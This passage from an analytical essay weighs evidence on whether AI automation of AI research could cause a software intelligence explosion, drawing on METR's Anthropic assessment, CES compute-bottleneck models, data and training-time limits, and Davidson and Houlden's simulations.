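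Naam again relies on OpenAI's records of real research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete with 80% success were ones that would take a person about 15 minutes. Naam concludes that AI is far from being able to carry out the many successive steps of a research project that takes weeks.

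These records are better evidence about full automation than about the strength of the loop, because work that a researcher has to check still counts towards the condition if it saves time. The records also end in July. Smith, who published the essay, calls himself agnostic and notes that Naam's case depends on many assumptions. Naam writes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

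### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR staff worked with the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. They had access to benchmark scores of unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, the company's spending on AI agents over time, and about 15 interviews with key staff. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the assessment at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

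METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. More broadly, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

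The result depends partly on unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October. The estimate was 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models, and this is the figure in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace has not otherwise changed.

The finding can be roughly converted into OOMs of effective compute. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, cites Anthropic's estimate that the company's index used to rise by 15.5 points a year. If a point on that index is worth about as much as a point on the public ECI, the old pace was about 1 OOM a year, and a pace 1.9 times as fast is about 2 OOMs a year. At the faster pace, Davidson's 4 OOMs between partial and full automation would take two years instead of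 four.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If Anthropic's training compute kept growing at the industry's usual rate of about 0.65 OOMs a year, a doubling of the overall pace would mean that the contribution from everything else, mainly better algorithms and data, more than tripled, from roughly 0.4 to 1.3 OOMs a year.

METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stresses that this figure is very uncertain, according to Infobae. Taken literally, it means that Anthropic would now be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and that AI multiplies this by about 1.6. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). That seems close to METR's estimate, but METR also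 saw a private version of the report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

The claim that AI caused the acceleration is harder to accept without evidence than the claim that progress accelerated. AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four capability measures it examined, and the acceleration seemed to come from reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. After an initial jump, these models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR itself thinks causes other than AI assistance played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration.

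Outsiders can't check how METR separated the causes. The terms of access let Anthropic redact anything not already public from the full report of about 100 pages, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. It also reports that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret some of what they saw.

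Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). He wrote that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands in relation to its safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed that policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

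METR's result surprised many close followers of the subject, including METR's own team. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. Anthropic may already be most of the way to that threefold rate, although the evidence covers only one company and comes from a benchmark index, which measures effective compute indirectly. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. His extrapolation assumes that the last tasks will be no harder to automate than earlier ones.

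### Why a doubled pace settles so little

A loop too weak to sustain itself can still double the pace of progress. Suppose that the product in Cunningham and colleagues' condition is 0.5, and that hiring and new chips alone would bring one OOM of algorithmic progress in a certain time. The better AI that results from this OOM brings another half an OOM. That half brings a quarter, the quarter an eighth, and so on. The total is

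1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 OOMs.

Once the effect has built up, algorithms improve twice as fast as they would without the loop, as long as the company keeps hiring and buying chips at the same rate. If hiring and buying stop, progress slows. The staff survey's 9% per point gives a product of about 0.56, which would eventually make algorithmic progress 2.3 times as fast. The rough split of METR's figure implies a tripling, which needs a product of only about two-thirds.

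A loop strong enough to sustain itself would also pass through a doubled pace on its way up. The pace levels off if the product stays below 1, but keeps rising if the product is above 1, even when staff and chips stop growing. One year of scores from a handful of models is too little data to tell which case applies. Short-run estimates also depend heavily on which model is taken as the start of the faster trend. In Anthropic's earlier estimates, the speed-up is 1.86 times if the trend starts with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times if it starts one model later, with Opus 4.6.

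No one has held the outside inputs fixed, either. METR ruled out faster growth of training compute as the cause, but a laboratory can also accelerate by using many more chips to run experiments or AI agents, as OpenAI did with its coding agents. In that case, some of the speedup attributed to AI comes from the additional chips.

The estimated acceleration may also be wrong. Anthropic's index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, where AI may be improving faster than elsewhere, and the company's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. However, METR saw no sign that limits on algorithms, compute or data would stop further progress within 12 months, though its view of these limits changed several times during the assessment and it isn't confident in the current one. If AI takes over more research tasks during those 12 months,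 the acceleration could increase.

Polls of Anthropic's staff allow a crude test of whether the loop has strengthened since the spring. Reported productivity doubled between Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October. To meet the threshold of 15% per index point, that doubling would have to come from a gain of less than 4.5 points. At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic gains about 29 points a year, or 4.5 points in less than two months. If about four months of progress separated the two models, the newer one is nearly 10 points better, and each point added about 7% to productivity. Even the most enthusiastic staff reports, taken at face value, would then put the loop at about half the required strength. The four months is a guess, and the scores that would replace it are not public. The polls are also too weak to rule out a stronger loop.

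## Experiments, data and training time as bottlenecks

A fully automated laboratory could run millions of AI researchers, but they would have to share the chips that thousands of people use for experiments today. Testing an idea for a better training method usually requires training a model. If the chips are already busy, adding researchers mostly makes the queue longer. The AI researchers also need chips to run on, which leaves fewer for experiments.

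### How far labour can replace compute

Suppose each research result takes a week of thinking followed by a week of computing. Researchers who think infinitely fast would eliminate only the first week, so results would arrive at most twice as fast. If better thinking could also shrink the experiments, the limit would be higher.

Economists describe such cases with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Davidson, applies it to AI research:

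Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experimental compute and L is research labour, all set to 1 today. The weight α measures how much compute matters relative to labour, and Davidson sets it at 0.5. The parameter ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. If ρ is 1, they are perfect substitutes. If ρ is 0, extra labour helps less and less, but there is no limit to how far it can raise the pace of progress. If ρ is negative, there is a limit, as in the laboratory that needs a week of each, where ρ is −1.

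To find the ceiling, let L grow without limit while K stays at 1. With a negative ρ, L^ρ shrinks to zero, which leaves Y = α^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 this is

0.5^(−5) = 32,

so research could never go more than about 30 times as fast as today on the same chips, however many researchers the laboratory added and however clever they were.

| ρ | Pace with 2× the labour | 100× | 1,000× | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
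| 0 | 1.41 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 1.41 | 7.7 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling also depends heavily on α, the weight on compute. With ρ at −0.2, the ceiling falls from 32 to 7.6 if α is two thirds and rises to 243 if α is one third.

Davidson was told that estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which gives ceilings of roughly 2 to 100. Researchers at Epoch AI had cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate for American manufacturing, which is equivalent to a ρ of about −0.4. They argued that with a value like this, any acceleration from software alone would fade before efficiency improved tenfold.

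A loop can fail even without a ceiling. If ρ is 0 and labour has a weight of one half, 1% more labour adds only 0.5% to research effort, so the returns to research effort, r, must exceed 2 instead of 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill make this adjustment in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, giving compute a weight of about two thirds, which cuts the effective returns roughly threefold, to below 1. If ρ is negative, the required r rises as labour grows. With ρ at −0.2 and equal weights today, r would have to exceed 3.5 once labour had grown 100-fold, and 5 once it had grown 1,000-fold.

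### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate ρ with data from AI laboratories instead of factories. They used the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ), which is above 1 when ρ is positive and below 1 when ρ is negative.

In Whitfill and Wu's model, if AI can fully replace human researchers and the number of chips stays fixed, whether algorithmic efficiency grows explosively depends on σ. If σ is above 1, growth is explosive when r is above 1, as in the calculations without experiments. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, explosive growth requires ideas to become easier to find as technology advances. If ideas did become easier to find, a constant human staff could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

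A laboratory's spending reveals something about σ. If the price of compute falls relative to wages, a laboratory that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more compute per employee. The equation is

ln(K ÷ H) = σ × ln(w ÷ p) + constant,

where K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. An estimate of 2 would mean that when compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, laboratories use about 2% more of it per employee.

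The data include 27 observations, one for each company and year, covering DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook, and compute prices come from the rental rates of the chips each company probably used. Wages come partly from the accounts of DeepMind and OpenAI and partly from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research before 2025.

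This equation gives an estimate for σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rises to 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. Compute and labour would then be good substitutes, with a ρ of about 0.6.

The other version of the model assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. It replaces research compute with the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is research compute divided by training compute. This version estimates σ at −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

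The two versions give different results because one uses the price of compute and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if compute can replace people. But training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on experiments even as each one became more expensive, so they probably can't do without them.

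### Why the data cannot decide

Adding training compute to the equation completely changes the estimate of σ. This counts against the simpler version, which implies that the estimate shouldn't change. But the frontier version has a worse problem with its data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments the same for every company in every year. Once training compute is in the equation, the estimate of σ depends only on how headcounts moved with prices, because the data contain no information about how many experiments laboratories chose to run.

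The ratio itself is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures may be based on different definitions of experiments. The equation's constant would absorb an error that stayed the same every year, but a ratio that changed over the decade could bias both estimates.

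The headcounts include sales and operations staff. Wages, prices and compute all followed strong trends, which makes their effects hard to separate. Causation may also run both ways, since a company that expects to need a lot of compute may hire different people. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues conclude that if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, the limited data suggest that a software intelligence explosion isn't possible.

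Ho and Whitfill propose to settle the matter with experiments inside laboratories, including randomised compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues describe a version in which a laboratory gives its teams random amounts of labour and compute and compares their progress, though they admit this would be expensive. Varying AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

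The table of ceilings suggests that doubling labour would be too small a change to distinguish between these values of ρ. Twice the labour raises the pace by a factor of 1.41 if ρ is 0 and 1.38 if it is −0.4. No manager could judge that difference, and few experiments could detect it. With 100 times the labour, the factors are 10 and 3.9. A laboratory cannot hire 100 times as many people for one team, but it could give a team 100 times as many AI agents while keeping its budget for experiments fixed.

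### Davidson's reply

One of Davidson's objections to using estimates from manufacturing rests on the same arithmetic. In Forethought's note, he says these studies often cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, and he calls it "heroic" to apply their results to a thousandfold or millionfold increase in labour. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey he cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one.

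Estimates over longer periods tend to give a ρ closer to 0. Charles Jones suggests that firms can't make good use of a sudden influx of workers at first, but eventually invent production methods that suit the larger workforce. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. They could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make every piece of software run faster. A washing-machine factory has far less scope for such improvements. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so he puts ρ between −0.2 and 0.

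Smaller experiments are the most important part of his case. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, as the scaling laws of Kaplan and Hoffmann show. Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a laboratory can test twice as many models of that ability on the same chips. It can also run twice as many AI researchers if the compute needed to run each one has halved too. When both inputs double, Y doubles whatever the value of ρ, and the condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1.

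Better algorithms do not ease the bottleneck if progress depends on the number of experiments near the frontier. They make a laboratory's experiments and its main training run more efficient by the same amount, so the frontier advances and the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. Davidson replies in the Forethought note that this number has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a good argument against the strictest form of the bottleneck. But the number of researchers rose steeply over the same period, and progress might have been faster still with more large experiments.

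There is also some evidence that small experiments miss the best ideas. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports his University of Chicago team's finding that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. This fits Gundlach's finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale.

A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a forum copy of Davidson's note, objects that the equation treats labour and compute symmetrically. By that equation, a company whose only computer was a man with an abacus could have concluded that even modern chips would speed up its research only about fourfold. The compute available for experiments has varied by around eight orders of magnitude. The objection is weaker than it looks, because the fourfold ceiling assumes that labour and compute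 matter equally at the starting point. In a company with one abacus, compute would be by far the scarcer input, so adding more could speed up research by much more than fourfold. The example does show that the answer depends on how short of compute laboratories are now, and α = 0.5 is only an assumption about that.

Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that, despite limits on compute, effective training compute will rise by at least five orders of magnitude in under a year without new hardware. Within his range for ρ, he expects compute to be a minor bottleneck while total research labour is one to three orders of magnitude above the human contribution, and a major one once the gap reaches about five.

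### Training runs that take months

Even a laboratory that could run unlimited experiments would need time to train its next model. Chan and colleagues report that frontier training runs can take three months or more. At that pace, a laboratory could train at most four generations a year if each has to finish before the next begins.

Forethought replies that better algorithms can shorten training as well as improve the model. For example, if training becomes four times as efficient between one model and the next, the laboratory can use a factor of two to halve the length of the run and the other factor of two to train a better model. If this happens in every generation, the runs keep halving in length, which in principle produces the shrinking generation times that Ord considers necessary for an infinite explosion.

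However, shortening the runs in this way halves each generation's progress, measured in OOMs. Five fourfold gains would raise the effective compute of a training run 32-fold instead of 1,024-fold. The example also assumes that AI researchers find each gain as soon as the last run ends. In practice, testing and repairing a new model would take some minimum time.

A laboratory can also improve a model without repeating pretraining, by giving it better tools or more practice on tasks. Chan and colleagues know of no direct evidence on how much either approach can improve a model. A few large steps a year can still add up to very fast progress, so training time seems more likely to limit the final stages of an acceleration than to prevent its start.

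### Data that AI cannot generate or check

After 2028, the amount of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, according to research that Chan and colleagues cite. Human experts can write more examples, but they may struggle to show how to do something better than any human can.

Developers have avoided a shortage of data in mathematics and programming by using reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Much AI research suits this approach, because an agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the model learns faster. In biology, the equivalent check may be a slow and expensive laboratory experiment. A shortage of data could therefore produce the narrow acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues describe.

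Researchers disagree about how much past progress depended on new data. Cunningham and colleagues contrast Millidge's view that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data with a 2024 study of language models, in which Ho and colleagues found that most progress had made existing data more useful. If Ho and colleagues are right, better algorithms get more out of the available data, and a shortage need not stop the loop. But their study covers pretraining up to 2023, before practice on checkable tasks became important, so it provides little evidence about data for the research skills that models still lack.

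### Research judgement

If people still do 5% of the research at their old speed, progress can't be more than 20 times as fast, however good AI is at the rest. Halving their share doubles the limit, so slow tasks need not stop an acceleration if AI keeps taking them over quickly enough. Chan and colleagues cite a mathematical model by Davidson and three economists in which this holds when AI automates both software and hardware research. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard.

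Choosing what to work on is the bottleneck most often proposed, but the evidence for it is mixed. Reviewers have rated AI research ideas highly compared with human ones, and AI systems can sometimes predict better than experts which ideas will work. However, a study of attempts at autonomous research, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, found weaknesses in both judgement and execution. AI systems also have a poor record on complex debugging, which suggests that choosing what to work on is not their only difficulty.

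Judgement also affects how much the compute bottleneck matters. A researcher who picks the right experiment four times as often needs a quarter of the chips to make the same number of discoveries. If AI acquires this skill, a laboratory can make many more discoveries with the chips it has, but if AI only gets faster at writing code, it will use those chips to test ideas that a good researcher would have rejected. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on unpublished papers did this.

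### Low-hanging apples

An agent may also run out of improvements that it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, slowly. A robot picks faster but reaches only the lower branches, up to a height λ. (This λ is unrelated to the one in the Jones equation.) If the apples are spread evenly, the share still on the tree is

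λ × e^(−h − a) + (1 − λ) × e^(−h),

where h and a measure how much picking people and robots have done.

Suppose a tree starts with 100 apples, 40 of them within a robot's reach, and people have already picked half the apples at every height. The robot can pick the remaining 20 low apples, but it can't reach the other 30, even with more time or the help of a second identical robot.

If the robot picks ten times as fast per dollar as a person, a sensible laboratory stops using it once it has picked five sixths of the low apples that people left. After that, a dollar spent on people achieves more because they can search the whole tree. Progress then continues at the old human rate, from a better position. Each new model therefore brings a single jump here, whereas in the Jones equation better AI permanently adds to research effort.

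The evidence from early 2026 fits this picture quite well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on the training of a small language model. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time to reach GPT-2's level by 11%. He called them real improvements but not groundbreaking research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, the contest where METR's agents used up the easy gains after spending a few thousand dollars, Muon, a human invention, cut training time by 21%, while two improvements credited to AI cut it by about 1% each. On a loose reading of such results, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that an agent's contribution to a well-studied problem is worth a week to a month of professional work, and running the agent twice doesn't double that contribution.

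Some gains have been larger. Google's AlphaEvolve agent made one important piece of Gemini's training code 23% faster. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do best in areas such as the prompts and software around a model, where testing many ideas takes little compute. They expect less in pretraining, where finding out whether a change works at scale takes a lot of compute.

The loop can still sustain itself if the robot grows by eating the apples. The apples in the next ten centimetres of the tree must make it grow by more than ten centimetres, which is possible if enough of them hang just above its current reach. No one knows how many do. Jumps from frequent model releases can also look like smooth acceleration, so the doubled pace that METR found at Anthropic could be a series of separate gains that will end if new models stop bringing further improvements within reach. But the apple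 model leaves out the help that AI gives to human researchers, which could continue between the jumps.

### What a binding limit adds to the distance

METR saw no sign at Anthropic that compute or data would stop progress within a year, so these limits may matter mainly for later orders of magnitude of progress. If either does become a bottleneck, better algorithms alone will no longer be enough to supply the remaining progress. Generating practice data takes compute because models have to make many failed attempts. If AI lacks judgement or can't find the harder improvements, the laboratory needs a more capable model, which requires a larger training run unless algorithms improve.

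The CES equation can be used to estimate roughly how far software could improve without more chips for experiments. Suppose unlimited AI labour raises research to its 32-fold ceiling overnight, the number of chips stays fixed, and λ and β in the Jones equation are both 1. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency then halves the growth rate, so progress returns to its old pace once efficiency has risen 32-fold, or 1.5 OOMs, and continues to slow after that. If efficiency had been tripling every year, those 1.5 OOMs would take about 11 months instead of a little over three years. With the manufacturing estimate of ρ, efficiency rises only 0.75 OOMs before progress returns to its old pace, which is consistent with Epoch AI's claim that the acceleration would end within one OOM.

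Both figures assume unlimited labour, which is too optimistic, and no fall in the compute each experiment needs, which may be too pessimistic. Both would rise in proportion to r, reaching about 2.3 and 1.1 OOMs if r were 1.5.

Progress beyond that point requires more chips. In this example, ten times as many chips add one OOM to training compute and also raise the ceiling on research tenfold, which eventually yields another OOM from algorithms. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to data that Cunningham and colleagues cite, so a laboratory with a constant share of that stock would take almost two years to get them.

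## How many orders of magnitude are still available

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 study by Epoch AI, gives the best-known estimate of how large training runs can become. It concluded that a run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be possible by 2030. Epoch AI considered four possible limits: electric power, chip manufacturing, data, and a "latency wall", meaning delays within a training run that extra chips can't remove. It expected power to run short first, then chips.

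The figure for 2030 is 400 times the largest published estimate for a past run, which Epoch AI gives for xAI's Grok 4. That leaves 2.6 OOMs, or somewhat less if the closed models of 2026 used more. Multiplying by ten years of algorithmic gains since 2020, at 3 and at 6 times a year, gives

2 × 10^29 × 3^10 ≈ 1.2 × 10^34 FLOP

2 × 10^29 × 6^10 ≈ 1.2 × 10^37 FLOP.

Davidson's requirement for AI that can perform all cognitive tasks is 10^36 FLOP. Developers would end the decade almost 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) short of it at the slower rate of algorithmic progress and 1 OOM past it at the faster rate. At either rate, they would pass Crox's requirement of 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The difference between the two rates adds up to 3 OOMs by 2030, which is more than all the remaining growth in training compute.

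Epoch AI's later report *AI in 2030* projects that compute, investment, data, hardware and energy will keep growing until 2030 unless investors lose confidence, governments regulate tightly, chips or energy run short, or AI automates much of the research. Another later Epoch AI publication, *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, is less optimistic. It argues that larger projects take longer to build and that, because returns are uncertain, investors will probably expand in steps and wait to see what each step earns.

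Growth at the largest sites showed little sign of slowing in 2026. The record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Developers can spread a training run over several sites if one site can't get enough power. Epoch AI notes that Google DeepMind has already done this.

### When spending meets the size of the economy

Money may become a tighter limit than power or chips, and the labs' growth is also limited by how much of the world's compute they already use. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share has been rising. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% after five years. After that,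 their compute can grow little faster than the world's total.

Total AI computing power is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs has. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Total computing power has grown faster than that, but if sales continue to grow 2.5-fold a year, its growth will eventually slow to the same rate, or 0.4 OOMs a year.

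Even this needs rapidly rising spending. Investment in AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so if compute is to grow fourfold, spending has to grow by a factor of

4 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 3.1

every year. From $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $29 trillion in 2030, or about a quarter of world output. Dario Amodei envisions spending of "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", in words that Wachter quotes in a 2026 paper on AI and economic growth. That would allow one or two more years at this pace but not many more. Epoch AI considers continued fourfold growth feasible only if AI makes the economy itself grow dramatically faster.

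Suppose it doesn't, and spending can rise only in line with output, at about 3% a year. The amount of compute that developers buy each year then grows by a factor of

1.3 × 1.03 ≈ 1.34,

or 0.13 OOMs. This is a fifth of the 0.65 OOMs a year at which training compute has grown, and a full OOM would take almost eight years.

The slowdown would be gradual, because chips last several years and each year's purchases would still be large compared with the existing stock. If the stock tripled in the last year of fast growth and no chips wore out, it would grow almost tenfold over the next five years before settling at the lower rate. A laboratory could also devote more of its compute to final training runs. If these take only a tenth of its research compute, using all of it for a single run would give a one-time gain of one OOM but leave nothing for experiments.

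The supply of automated researchers may grow faster than the supply of training compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* includes an estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year when its computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

### How much better algorithms could become

The room for better algorithms is harder to estimate, because nobody knows what the best possible training method looks like. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse assume that algorithmic efficiency and training compute will keep growing in the same proportion as before. If training compute can grow another 10,000-fold within a decade, algorithmic efficiency would then rise about 1,000-fold, for a total of 7 orders of magnitude. They think a software feedback loop could add 6 more. The 10,000-fold increase appears to be measured from GPT-4, in which case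 part of it has already happened, since Grok 4 used about 25 times as much compute.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate where AI progress has to end by comparing AI with human learning, since extrapolating a trend can't show its limit. A human brain performs about 10^24 FLOP as a person grows up. Davidson and colleagues expect GPT-6 to take 10^29 FLOP to train, if it exceeds GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. If that model matched a person, and each of its operations were as useful as one of the brain's, human learning would be 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more efficient. They add 4 to 12 OOMs for ways to improve on human learning, which gives a total of 9 to 17, with a central figure of 13.

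Davidson and Houlden make a more cautious version of the same estimate in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They assume that the first AI to fully automate AI research takes 10^28 FLOP to train, which would make its training 4 OOMs less efficient than human learning, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 6. The table shows what they think could improve on human learning.

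| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10–100,000× |
| Spending all the time on relevant material | 3–10× |
| Better teaching material | 3–300× |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× |
| Combining the best of human variation | 3–10× |
| Better learning rules than evolution found | 3–30× |
| Direct exchange of information between copies | 3–10× |

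Together these multiply to between 4 and 14 OOMs. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of the range to 10 because some entries probably overlap. Their total is 6 to 16 OOMs, with a midpoint of 11.

The comparison with human learning leaves out evolution. A newborn's brain already has a structure that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce, whereas a model starts from random numbers. The genome shows that a very efficient learning method can be short enough to write down, but not that researchers can find one. The estimate also depends on how much compute the first automated researcher needs. If 10^27 FLOP is enough, its algorithms are already closer to the brain's efficiency, and the room for improvement shrinks by one order of magnitude.

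The largest entry in the table relies on the Chinchilla rule, which recommends about 20 tokens of training data per parameter. A person has about 10^14 synapses but lives for only about 10^9 seconds. If a synapse counts as a parameter and a second as a token, people learn from far less data than the rule recommends. Nobody knows whether a rule for language models applies to brains, and a second of sight and sound may contain much more information than a token of text.

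All these gains are also far larger than any on record. The compute needed to match GPT-2 has fallen by less than 3 OOMs since 2019. That comparison only partly tests the estimates, because Davidson and Houlden ask how much more capable a model could become with the same training compute. They think there is less room to reduce the compute needed for a fixed ability, since no method could train a human-level AI on a pocket calculator.

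Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, bounds the efficiency of conventional chips. It allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, or 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule if each operation erases about ten bits. Chips now perform about 10^13 FLOP per joule, so Davidson and colleagues count roughly 6 OOMs of possible improvement, only 2 of which seem reachable with current technology. They estimate that solar power on Earth could support another 5 OOMs from building more chips. These gains need new factories and power stations, so they aren't available to a loop that runs on software alone.

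### How far a software loop would run

The remaining room for improvement sets only an upper limit on progress. Davidson and Houlden estimate how much of that room automated researchers would use, and how quickly, by simulating a laboratory that has just fully automated AI research and gets no more chips. They define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which multiplies research labour by 900.

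Progress speeds up by much less, because experiments still need chips and researchers working in parallel get in each other's way. Davidson and Houlden allow for software progress to speed up by 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. Answers from five AI researchers they cite imply a tenfold speed-up in this scenario, and a simple economic model gives 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easy improvements by then.

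After the initial jump, the simulation follows the rule

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).

Here r is the returns to research effort, already reduced to account for the fixed number of chips, and p is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the number of AI researchers doubles. The median value of r is 1.2, within a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and the median value of p is 0.3. With every doubling of software, r falls by the same amount until it reaches zero at the limit. This steady decline is a guess, and returns could instead collapse much earlier or stay high until just before the limit.

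Davidson and Houlden define a doubling of software as any improvement worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers, and estimate that one has recently taken three months. Their median case assumes an eightfold speed-up, which shortens that to 11 days, and 11 OOMs of room, which they convert into 44 doublings. r therefore falls by 0.027 with each doubling and drops below 1 after eight doublings, less than three months after the start. A doubling then takes just under ten days. Progress slows from there, and by the end of the year software has doubled about 26 times, compared with four times in a normal year.

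That is six and a half years of software progress in one year. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to compute, so it counts as a little over three years of overall progress. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute they assume, that is slightly more than 3 OOMs.

In this median case, almost all of the compression comes from the initial jump. If each doubling had kept taking 11 days, the laboratory would have made four years of overall progress. Over the year, the falling r slows progress more than the early acceleration speeds it up. Much greater compression requires both an r well above 1 and limits that are far away.

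To cover such cases, Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times with random values from their ranges.

| Overall AI progress, in years at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

The results barely change if the laboratory has to spend part of its gains on shortening training runs. In another variant, where AI's help builds up over five years before full automation, the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, probably because that variant starts with a higher r and more distant limits.

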